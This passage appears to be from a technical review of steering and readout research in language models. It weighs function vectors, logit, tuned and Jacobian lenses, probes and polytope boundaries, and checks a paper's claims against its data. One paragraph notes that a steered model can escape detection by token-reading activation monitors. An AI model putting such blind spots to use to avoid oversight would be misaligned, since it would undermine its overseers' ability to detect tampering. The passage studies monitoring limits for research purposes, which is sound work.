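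Nadaf writes that steering accuracy meets or exceeds lens accuracy for every task on every model. The three "decodable only" cells contradict this, since the lens scores above 0.10 in them and steering scores below it. In the paper's full table, the lens has the higher score in 12 of the 72 cells. Six of these are for the sentiment task, which Nadaf excludes in one passage. The other six are all on Mistral, including translation on the base model, where the lens scores 1.000 and steering scores 0.92.

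### The tuned lens and a nonlinear probe

Nadaf considered whether the logit lens fails because middle layers store answers in a different format, and trained a simplified tuned lens to correct for this. The tuned lens rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. It made only one of the 14 unreadable cells readable, the one for first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the score rose to 0.128. On average, the readings became slightly worse.

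The tuned lens's failure to find the answer is weaker evidence than it appears. Unlike the full tuned lens in earlier work, Nadaf's version cannot mix coordinates, so it would miss an answer stored along a rotated direction. This restriction makes a failure less convincing, not more, as Nadaf argues, because a weaker decoder leaves more places where the information could still be. The lens was also trained to predict the final activation of the same unsteered run. If that run ends without naming the capital, even a perfect tuned lens should not find it.

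The next decoder was a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. Nadaf trained it on 80% of a task's inputs and tested it on the rest. A probe this large can score well by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained a second one as a control, using the same activations but shuffling the answers among the inputs. A task counted as decodable only if the real probe scored at least 0.10 and beat the control by at least 0.05.

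The probe closed five of the original ten gaps.

| Model | Task | Logit lens | Probe | Control | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | Capitals | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | Yes |
| Llama, base | Categories | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | Yes |
| Llama, base | First letters | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | No |
| Llama, base | Colours | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | No |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | First letters | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | Yes |
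| Gemma, instruction-tuned | First letters | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | Yes |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | Colours | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | No |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Capitals | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Colours | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | No |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Synonyms | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | No |

Without the control, the probe would have seemed to read colours in all six models. But the test cannot detect colours even if they are there, because the task has only about eight different answers and a probe gets credit when the right one is among its top ten. Both probes can score highly by listing every colour, so the difference between their scores is meaningless. Three of the five remaining gaps are for colours.

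When each input has its own answer, as with countries and their capitals, the test answers never appear as answers in training, so the probe isn't trained to predict them. This would explain why it scored 0.000 for capitals on the base Gemma model, where the plain logit lens reached 0.933. It also scored 0.000 for past tenses on both Mistral models, where the lens reached 1.000. Its success on Llama's capitals may come from answers that begin with the same token, and was measured on at most 18 test countries, each counted once per template.

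Nadaf describes the five remaining cells as invisible to every decoder tried. The test could not have detected an answer for colours, and it was badly suited to synonyms. The only other cell is first letters on the base Llama model, where the probe beat its control by only 0.022.

### Is Mistral different?

On Mistral, steering often made answers readable with the lens. For colours on the instruction-tuned model, the score for one template rose from 0.012 to 0.918. Scores for capitals and first letters on Llama were low. To explain the difference, Nadaf proposes that the vector leads Mistral to write the answer in a form the unembedding can decode, whereas in Llama and Gemma it changes attention or switches MLP neurons without leaving a readable trace.

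The examples compare different tasks. For capitals, which were tested on both Llama and Mistral, the reading on the instruction-tuned Mistral model rose by only 0.078, so the two families look alike. For first letters, Mistral's reading rose by as much as 1.000 while Llama's stayed near zero, but the lens seems to measure the wrong token for Llama on this task. The three families' tokenizers treat leading spaces differently, so the split may reflect which expected tokens match the models' real output. Nadaf does not test this.

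Two other measurements give the proposal little support. One is activation patching, in which Nadaf copied activations from a run with a working vector into a run with a vector from the wrong template to see whether accuracy recovered. Llama recovered more than the instruction-tuned Gemma model, although the proposal groups those two families together. Individual results also changed a lot between versions of the paper, with recovery for antonyms on the base Mistral model going from perfect to 0.07.

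The other measurement is the length of the vectors. Longer vectors transferred slightly better on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, but the correlation was 0.13, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in transfer. On the base model the correlation was about zero.

Nadaf concludes in the ICML abstract that tools based on token readings cannot detect such interventions in the most widely used model families. The evidence supports a narrower warning, that a model may have been steered even if a monitor that reads tokens from its activations finds nothing suspicious.

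### Features that read and features that steer

Research on sparse autoencoders provides independent evidence that the features useful for reading a model can differ from those useful for steering it. Nadaf cites work by Arad and colleagues, who distinguished input features from output features and found that few dictionary entries are both. An input feature responds to a recognisable property of the text, while an output feature changes the model's output in a recognisable way when a researcher adds it.

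One reason is that a sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each entry, one to detect the entry in an activation and one to add it back when rebuilding the activation. Researchers usually label an entry by what the first vector detects, but steering uses the second. An entry that detects French text in an early layer might help the model work out the grammar of a sentence without making the model write in French.

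This evidence is broader than Nadaf's because it includes directions that are readable but steer badly. However, an entry counts as readable here if it responds to a property of the input, whereas a function vector is readable if its effect on the output can be read in advance. An entry's effect on the output could be readable in advance even if the entry does not respond to a property of the input.

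### Removing the readable part

A more direct test of whether a steering vector depends on its readable part is to remove that part. *Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) proposes this test for vectors that make a model more or less deceptive. Such a vector might change a representation of deception that later layers use, or it might only lower the scores of words such as "lie" and "trick".

To first order, adding a small vector v at a middle layer changes the final scores by

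U(I + M)v = Uv + UMv

Here U is the unembedding, adjusted for the final normalization, and I is the identity matrix. M collects the responses of all the attention and MLP steps in between. The first term is the direct path, in which the residual stream carries v unchanged to the output. The second is the indirect path through later layers, which the logit lens leaves out.

Gupta's method takes a list of relevant tokens and subtracts the part of v that lies in the space spanned by their rows of U. The remaining vector, v⊥, has no direct effect on any token in the list. A researcher then steers with both vectors and compares the results:

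ρ = (effect of v⊥) / (effect of v)

If the full vector reduces a deception score by 20 points and v⊥ reduces it by 15, ρ is 0.75. A value near 1 would mean that most of the effect comes from later layers, and a value near 0 would suggest that the vector worked by shifting the model's output toward or away from the listed words.

One cannot remove the direct effect on every token at once. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, and its unembedding has full rank, so the only vector with no direct effect on any score is the zero vector. The result therefore depends on which tokens are on the list. If the list includes "lie" but not "fib", v⊥ can still change the score of "fib" directly. Gupta suggests repeating the test with several lists to see whether ρ is stable.

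A low value would also be ambiguous. The removed part can feed later layers as well as the output, so removing it may weaken both paths. The remaining vector may also have less effect simply because it is shorter, and it may not reach a boundary that the full vector crosses. Removing a random part of the same length would help control for the change in length.

Gupta's paper sets out the method and leaves the experiments to a separate plan. Todd and colleagues ran nearly the reverse experiment on function vectors. They built a vector to favour the antonym vector's top tokens, and it kept little of the antonym vector's effect. If the readable part has so little effect alone, removing it should leave ρ high, but this remains a prediction. The two experiments may not agree when the layers in between are nonlinear.

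### The Jacobian lens

A readout that includes the indirect path might recognise a function vector that the logit lens cannot. The Jacobian lens does this by averaging the model's own responses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it for each layer ℓ as

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t is the position of the activation and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text. To read an activation h, one computes

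softmax(U·Norm(J_ℓh))

and looks at the tokens with the highest probabilities. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can also pick up words that the model is disposed to say further on, not only the next token.

The Jacobian lens and the logit lens mostly agree in the last few layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens shows sensible content where the logit lens does not. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens tends not to show such intermediate steps.

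Each token has a direction at each layer, its row of UJ_ℓ, which can be used to steer the model as well as to read it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested these directions in 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the model gave that word the highest score among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the exception, the rate was 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. The lens also predicted how the scores of other words would change, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

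So a direction in the middle of a network can be both readable and effective, though these examples are answer directions, each built to promote a single word.

### Reading arguments and reading instructions

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a concept's effect comes from the part the lens can read. They took the average activation for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a combination of 16 token directions and a remainder. They call the set of all such sparse combinations the J-space. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the lens, which is a method of reading, from the J-space, which is a set of activations. One can find the lens useful without accepting the larger claims about the J-space.

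The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category and then named it. Swapping the readable part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so on 5%. The readable part therefore had more effect than the remainder on which item the model named, which is the opposite of what Nadaf reports for function vectors.

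Other tasks hardly depend on the readable part. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the passage as French. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues list text continuation and one-step factual recall among the tasks the model can perform without the J-space. Naming a country's capital is one-step recall, so a vector for that task might well act outside the J-space too.

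Another of their experiments separates the task from the word it applies to. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the capital, language or continent of France, and the model answered for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the right answer for the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The argument of the question was therefore readable, and the model often used it. Function vectors supply the operation to perform on that argument.

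We don't yet know whether the Jacobian lens can make such an operation readable, though the calculation is easy. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes two ways to read a direction rather than an activation. One ranks all tokens by the dot product of their J-lens directions with the vector. The other looks for a few token directions that add up to approximately the same vector. Applied to the antonym vector, either method might produce "opposite", a list of common answers, or nonsense.

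Averaging a vector's effects over contexts is good for finding stable word meanings, but it tends to erase an effect that depends on the word in the prompt. Suppose the antonym vector raises the score of the right answer by 3 in every context. If 1,000 answers are equally common, each one's average increase is only 0.003, and any side effect larger than that will rank above them all if it is the same in every context. A vector for "cold" that raises the same score by 3 in every context keeps its full effect in the average.

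A Jacobian computed on one prompt would avoid this dilution but would still miss any part of the effect that begins only after the vector has moved the activation across a boundary. Running the real remaining layers, as the Geometric Lens does, would capture that part. But cutting off the context would also remove the country if the vector acts before attention has copied the country to the last position.

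Nadaf added Llama's capital vector at layer 4 of 32, or 12.5% of the way through the model, which may also be too early for the Jacobian lens. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through, and that earlier readings are noisy. If the reading at Llama's layer 4 is meaningless, it would not distinguish an instruction from an answer any better than the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens also works with single tokens, so it may have no direction for a task whose name takes several.

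Outside tests of the lens have had mixed results so far. The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older model. A fair test on function vectors would therefore use a model in which the lens already reads ordinary concepts well. It would also include a vector for a known answer at the same layer, to rule out the layer as the cause if the lens failed to read the function vector.

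## What each account predicts from layer to layer

A steering vector that works at one layer of a model can have no effect at another, and a readout that works near the output often fails near the input. The accounts differ in how they predict reading, steering and boundaries will change with depth, and researchers have measured some of these changes.

### The predictions

The claim that a feature has one direction throughout a layer's activation space implies nothing about other layers. A stricter version adds that the direction stays the same from layer to layer, since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A readout that detects the feature at one layer should then also detect it at later layers, and the effect of steering should be proportional to the steering strength at any layer. Polytope boundaries would have no particular connection with meaning.

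If a direction keeps its effect only locally, the range over which it does so should widen towards the output, because only neurons in later layers can change that effect. An activation in an early layer still has to pass through most of the network, whereas one in the last layer passes through only the final normalization and the unembedding.

A function vector depends on later layers to carry out its task, so it should work best when added in early or middle layers and hardly at all just before the output. The answer should become readable only some layers after the vector is added.

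| | One global direction | Locally valid directions | Function vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability with depth | Once a readout finds the feature, it keeps working at later layers | A readout fitted in one region can fail in another, but less often near the output | The vector reads as nonsense where it enters; the answer appears some layers later |
| Steering with depth | Proportional to strength at every layer | Proportional up to a limit, which lies further out in later layers | Strong in early or middle layers, close to zero at the end |
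| Region boundaries with depth | Unrelated to meaning at every layer | Denser between classes than within them, increasingly so towards the output | No prediction about density; adding the vector may cross boundaries |
| Evidence against | One vector has opposite effects on two ordinary activations | Effects change where no neurons switch, or stay the same where many do | The vector works equally well just before the output, or favours the same answers whatever the prompt |

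### Boundaries and jumps at different depths

Black and colleagues predicted that the difference in boundary density between and within classes would grow towards the output, and they found this trend in InceptionV1. They divided each density by the average over all pairs, so the trend should not result from later layers having fewer neurons after them.

Geometry could contribute to it, though. Deeper layers of a classifier bring images of the same class closer together and move different classes apart. In the earlier example with randomly angled boundaries, the density was 6% higher between activations 90° apart than between those 60° apart. If a later layer brings images of the same class to within 30° of each other while different classes stay 90° apart, the difference rises to 10%, even though the boundaries have no connection to meaning.

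Janiak and colleagues compared plotted curves at two layers of one language model, the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B. The output jumped more sharply when they moved from one prompt's activations to another's after layer 1 than after layer 7, where the curve was smoother but still had a jump near the middle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite earlier evidence for the same trend, in which plateaus become more pronounced as more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement. They therefore perturb layer 2 and measure the response at the second-to-last layer.

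The number of gates ahead of the activation cannot explain much of the difference in Qwen2-1.5B. Each layer has 8,960 gates, so about 242,000 lie ahead after layer 1 and 188,000 after layer 7, a drop of 22%. But the effects of successive layers multiply. If each layer stretched the middle of the path by 10%, the 27 layers after layer 1 would stretch it 13-fold, while the 21 layers after layer 7 would stretch it only 7-fold. This would happen with smooth activation functions as well as with sharp boundaries, so the result is consistent with the polytope account but doesn't rule out others.

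The class difference in InceptionV1 grows towards the output, while the jumps in Qwen2 become gentler. These trends are compatible because Black and colleagues measured where the remaining boundaries lie, whereas Janiak and colleagues measured how abruptly the output responds. A late layer can have few boundaries ahead of it, with most of those lying between classes.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts the polytopes that data reach in a two-layer transformer with ReLU MLPs. Across 220,738 samples, the first layer's neurons showed 67,313 different on/off patterns and the second layer's showed 145,834. That is an average of about three samples per pattern in the first layer and 1.5 in the second. Because each polytope holds fewer samples in the second layer, single polytopes are even less plausible as units of meaning there.

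Massive activations help keep boundaries away from the data. According to earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues summarise, massive activations shrink in the last few layers. They occur mostly at the first token of a text, at full stops and at line breaks. Researchers usually add function vectors at the last token of a prompt, where there may be no massive activation to keep the nearest boundaries away.

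### Early steering and late reading

Nadaf compared the layer where a function vector works best with the layer where the logit lens first decodes the answer in an unsteered run. On the base Llama model, the best steering layer averaged 11.0 for antonyms and 6.5 for capitals. The lens usually began to decode answers between layers 22 and 36 and was most accurate between layers 28 and 42. These ranges combine results from Llama and Mistral, which have 32 layers, and Gemma, which has 42.

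For past tenses on the instruction-tuned Llama model, steering worked best at layer 13.8 on average, and the lens first succeeded at layer 24, about 10 layers later. For capitals on the same model, the layers were 5.2 and 30, more than 24 layers apart. Nadaf takes the delay as a sign that the vector starts a process that needs many layers to finish.

The past-tense and antonym figures do not fit Nadaf's summary that steering works best at layers 2 to 8. Nadaf also describes capitals on the instruction-tuned Llama model as steerable but not decodable, although the lens finds them from layer 30.

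Activation patching suggests that the vectors act at different layers. Accuracy recovered most when Nadaf patched layers 12 to 18 on the base Llama model and layers 24 to 32 on the instruction-tuned one. Nadaf writes that these layers overlap substantially with the best steering layers, but on the instruction-tuned model they come long after 5.2 and 13.8. Late recovery is to be expected, because a late activation already contains the results of all the earlier processing, and copying it transfers something close to a finished answer. Patching therefore helps to locate the result, but not the layer where a vector should be added.

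The nonlinear probe produced a more awkward result, reading capitals best at layer 2 among the layers tested on the base Llama model. If the model had already retrieved the capital by then, a vector added at layer 4 would not need to start the retrieval and might only need to make the model output the capital. The probe read first letters best much later, at layer 38 of 42 on the instruction-tuned Gemma model and at the last layer on the instruction-tuned Llama model.

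The model has probably not computed the capital by layer 2. Within two layers, attention would have to move information about the country to the last position and the model would have to retrieve the capital. The probe may have learned only which first tokens are common among capitals. There are also so few test countries and so many layers to choose from that noise could easily move the peak. The result is still a problem for the argument from timing, because one decoder detects the capital at layer 2 and another detects it at layer 30 or not at all.

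### Why a late readout need not mean late computation

The logit lens can detect an answer only once it is in the format that the unembedding uses. Suppose layer 5 computes the answer and stores it along a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding's output, and layer 30 copies it to the answer token's own direction. The lens will first detect the answer at layer 30, which is 25 layers after the model computed it.

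*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the lens with a trained nonlinear correction to it in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. On prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the corrected readout was right 91% of the time at layer 5, whereas the plain lens scored zero until layer 18 and reached 60% at layer 20. A tuned lens found answers two to five layers earlier than the plain lens, so most of the gap remained. The correction may have learned some of the answers during its own training, because a table of which day follows which is short and easy to learn. For analogies and for word changes such as antonyms, the plain lens passed Billa's threshold before the trained readout did, so which readout succeeds first depends on the task and the thresholds chosen.

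Billa's steering results seem to contradict Nadaf's. In Gemma-2-2B, steering had no effect at the middle layer and worked only in late layers, where the lens could already decode the answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the rank correlation between the best lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

The two studies steer with different kinds of vectors. Billa takes the average activation on prompts with one particular answer, such as "Paris", and subtracts the average on prompts with other answers, which gives an answer direction. Billa explains the correlation by treating the readout as the unembedding applied to the activation plus the unembedding applied to the vector. This leaves out the layers between the steered layer and the unembedding, so it should be accurate only near the output. The function-vector account predicts that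 an answer direction will work late and a task vector early. But directions from the Jacobian lens can promote single words from halfway through a model, so the layer where a vector works cannot show on its own whether it is an instruction or an answer.

The best layer for steering is also an unreliable guide to when the model does the computation for the task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied a past-tense vector in Qwen and an English-to-Spanish vector in Llama. They ran each model on prompts with shuffled examples and replaced the activation at the last token with its value from the same prompt with correct examples. Replacing it at the steering layer and every later layer made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Replacing it only at the steering layer, block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama,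 produced less than 2% of the gain. So at that depth the last position normally lacks most of the information it needs for the task, which must arrive later, presumably through attention to the examples.

They also added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one, using two models and four word tasks. The effect disappeared when they subtracted the vector a few layers later, and survived only when they subtracted it late in the network. This suggests that the vector stays in the residual stream until later layers use it, and counts against the idea that early layers quickly turn it into a lasting representation of the task. Part of the effect was also tied to particular answer words. When the prompt changed which labels were correct, the unsteered model followed the change but the steering effect did not reverse, although it should have if the vector were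 purely an instruction.

The subtraction test assumes that the vector stays intact in the meantime, but other layers may alter it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers' contributions had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the one before. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

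If later layers have already removed a fifth of a steering vector, subtracting the whole vector leaves a fifth of it pointing the opposite way. Shih and colleagues used a vector in Qwen that was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts, so even this remainder would be about 15 times as long as that difference.

Steering vectors trained separately for each layer also test whether directions stay the same with depth. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that the change caused by an early vector soon becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. This is only modest evidence against the strict version of the global view, because nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. Nadaf cites work that found more than 800 such vectors that all made a model write code.

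### How the accounts fit together

The three accounts make claims about different parts of the same calculation. Let f be the part of the network from the steered layer to the final residual stream, and let J be its Jacobian at the activation h. In a ReLU network, if h and h + αv lie in the same polytope, then

f(h + αv) − f(h) = αJv

Doubling the strength α doubles the effect exactly. Black and colleagues accordingly write that within a polytope "the two views are identical". If the step crosses into other polytopes, each one contributes according to how much of the step lies inside it:

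f(h + αv) − f(h) = α₁J₁v + α₂J₂v + …

The strengths α₁, α₂ and so on add up to α. The earlier example of steering across a boundary has two terms, only one of which affects the readout.

On the global view, Jv is nearly the same for all ordinary activations, while on the local view it is nearly the same within a region but can differ between regions. The function-vector account is about how v differs from Jv. Applying the unembedding to v can give nonsense even when applying it to Jv gives a sensible answer, because J includes the later layers. A function vector can therefore be a global direction, if Jv hardly varies, or a locally valid one, if it varies between regions. An antonym vector that raises "cold" after "hot" and "hot" after "cold" would be locally valid, because Jv would have to change with the prompt.

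### A test that joins the accounts

In a ReLU network without attention or normalization, any departure from αJv means the step has crossed a boundary. But a step can cross many boundaries and produce little or no departure, because their effects can be tiny or cancel out. A test therefore has to measure the effect as well as count the boundaries.

1. Choose a layer and a prompt without examples. Take a function vector, an answer direction for the same task and a random direction, and scale all three to the same fraction of the activation's length.
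2. Add each vector in small steps of increasing strength. At each step, record the final residual stream and the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one.
3. At each step, record which gates in the later layers have changed sign since the step before.
4. Compare the real effect with the prediction of the Jacobian at the unsteered activation:

 error = ‖real effect − αJv‖ / ‖real effect‖

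5. Repeat for many prompts and at every layer.

If the error jumps where many gates switch together, and the strength at which this happens rises towards the output, the polytope account passes the test. If thousands of gates switch and the error stays small, the boundaries exist but have little effect, and a global direction is the simpler description. For the function vector, one would also apply the unembedding to Jv. If "cold" then ranks high after "hot", the vector's effect was readable all along and the logit lens was the wrong tool for reading it. If the right answer appears only in the real run, the vector probably depends on a nonlinear change such as a boundary crossing.

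The choice of output measure matters because probabilities can change nonlinearly even when everything inside the network changes linearly. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, α and 2α − 4. All three scores are linear in α, but the probability of the second token rises from 12% at α = 0 to 58% at α = 3, then falls to 2% at α = 8. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found this kind of rise and fall in real models steered at a middle layer. Measuring differences between scores avoids this problem.

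Attention, normalization and smooth activation functions can also make the response nonlinear without any neuron crossing a sharp boundary. One could remove the nonlinearity due to attention and normalization by repeating the run with the attention weights and normalization divisors frozen at their unsteered values. Any remaining nonlinearity would come from the MLPs. In models such as Llama, part of it would still come from multiplying two quantities inside each gated unit, so one would have to identify the rest from when the gates switch.

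Steering strengths must also suit the layer's depth. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering with sparse autoencoder features broke down at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, 92% of the way through. The strengths were multiples of the activation's length, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same settings pushed 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 and made the text incoherent. In a 9-billion-parameter model, most features at layer 36 needed more strength than the researchers had tried. Directions also vary so much that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave up on a single threshold for the end of a plateau. The most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive.

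### Parts of the test that researchers have done

When a change to an activation is small, its effect on later layers seems to be nearly proportional to its size. *Chaos in reason* (2026) perturbed one token's vector and followed the change through a language model. The size of the change at later layers scaled as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give 1. The change grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. The near-proportionality supports using the Jacobian close to an activation, but steering vectors are usually much larger than these perturbations.

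*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests how well gradients predict the effects of larger changes. The researchers replaced the outputs of components in small transformers trained on nested brackets and predicted the change in the model's loss from the gradient at the starting point. Once training had converged, these predictions were close to zero and often had the wrong sign. Averaging the gradient over 32 points along the path restored the match with the real effects, and the same happened in Pythia-70m. This was expected because the average gradient along a path must give the total change. The failure of the single gradient is more informative because it shows that the response changed along the path. Neurons switching on or off could have caused this, but so could attention or the loss function, which flattens out when a model is confident. The researchers also counted on/off patterns but did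 not check whether they changed where the prediction failed.

Black and colleagues ran an early version of the test in their scaling experiment, but they did not compare the effect of scaling with a Jacobian. Janiak and colleagues measured the output all along each path but counted gates only at the ends.

Shih and colleagues come closest for function vectors, because they measured score differences at two strengths. In Qwen, the full-strength vectors were 77 times as large as the natural difference between prompts and produced 54.4% of the reference gain. In Llama, they were 26 times as large and produced 82.4%. Rescaled to the natural size, the vectors produced only 0.7% of the gain in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't work at the natural scale.

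However, these numbers allow a rough check of whether the effect is proportional to the vector's length. In Qwen, a seventy-seventh of 54.4% is 0.7%, which exactly matches the measured value. The small vector had almost no effect simply because it was small, and there is no sign of a threshold. The large vector must switch a great many gates, so their effects on the answer either were small or largely cancelled out. In Llama, proportionality predicts 3.2%, and the measured value was about half that, which would fit a boundary that the small vector did not reach. But the estimate for the other small intervention in Llama had an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way, so the shortfall could easily be noise. Measurements at only two strengths also cannot show whether the curve bends one way and then back. Measuring a dozen strengths in between, and recording the gates at each,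 would settle whether either vector crosses a boundary that affects the answer.
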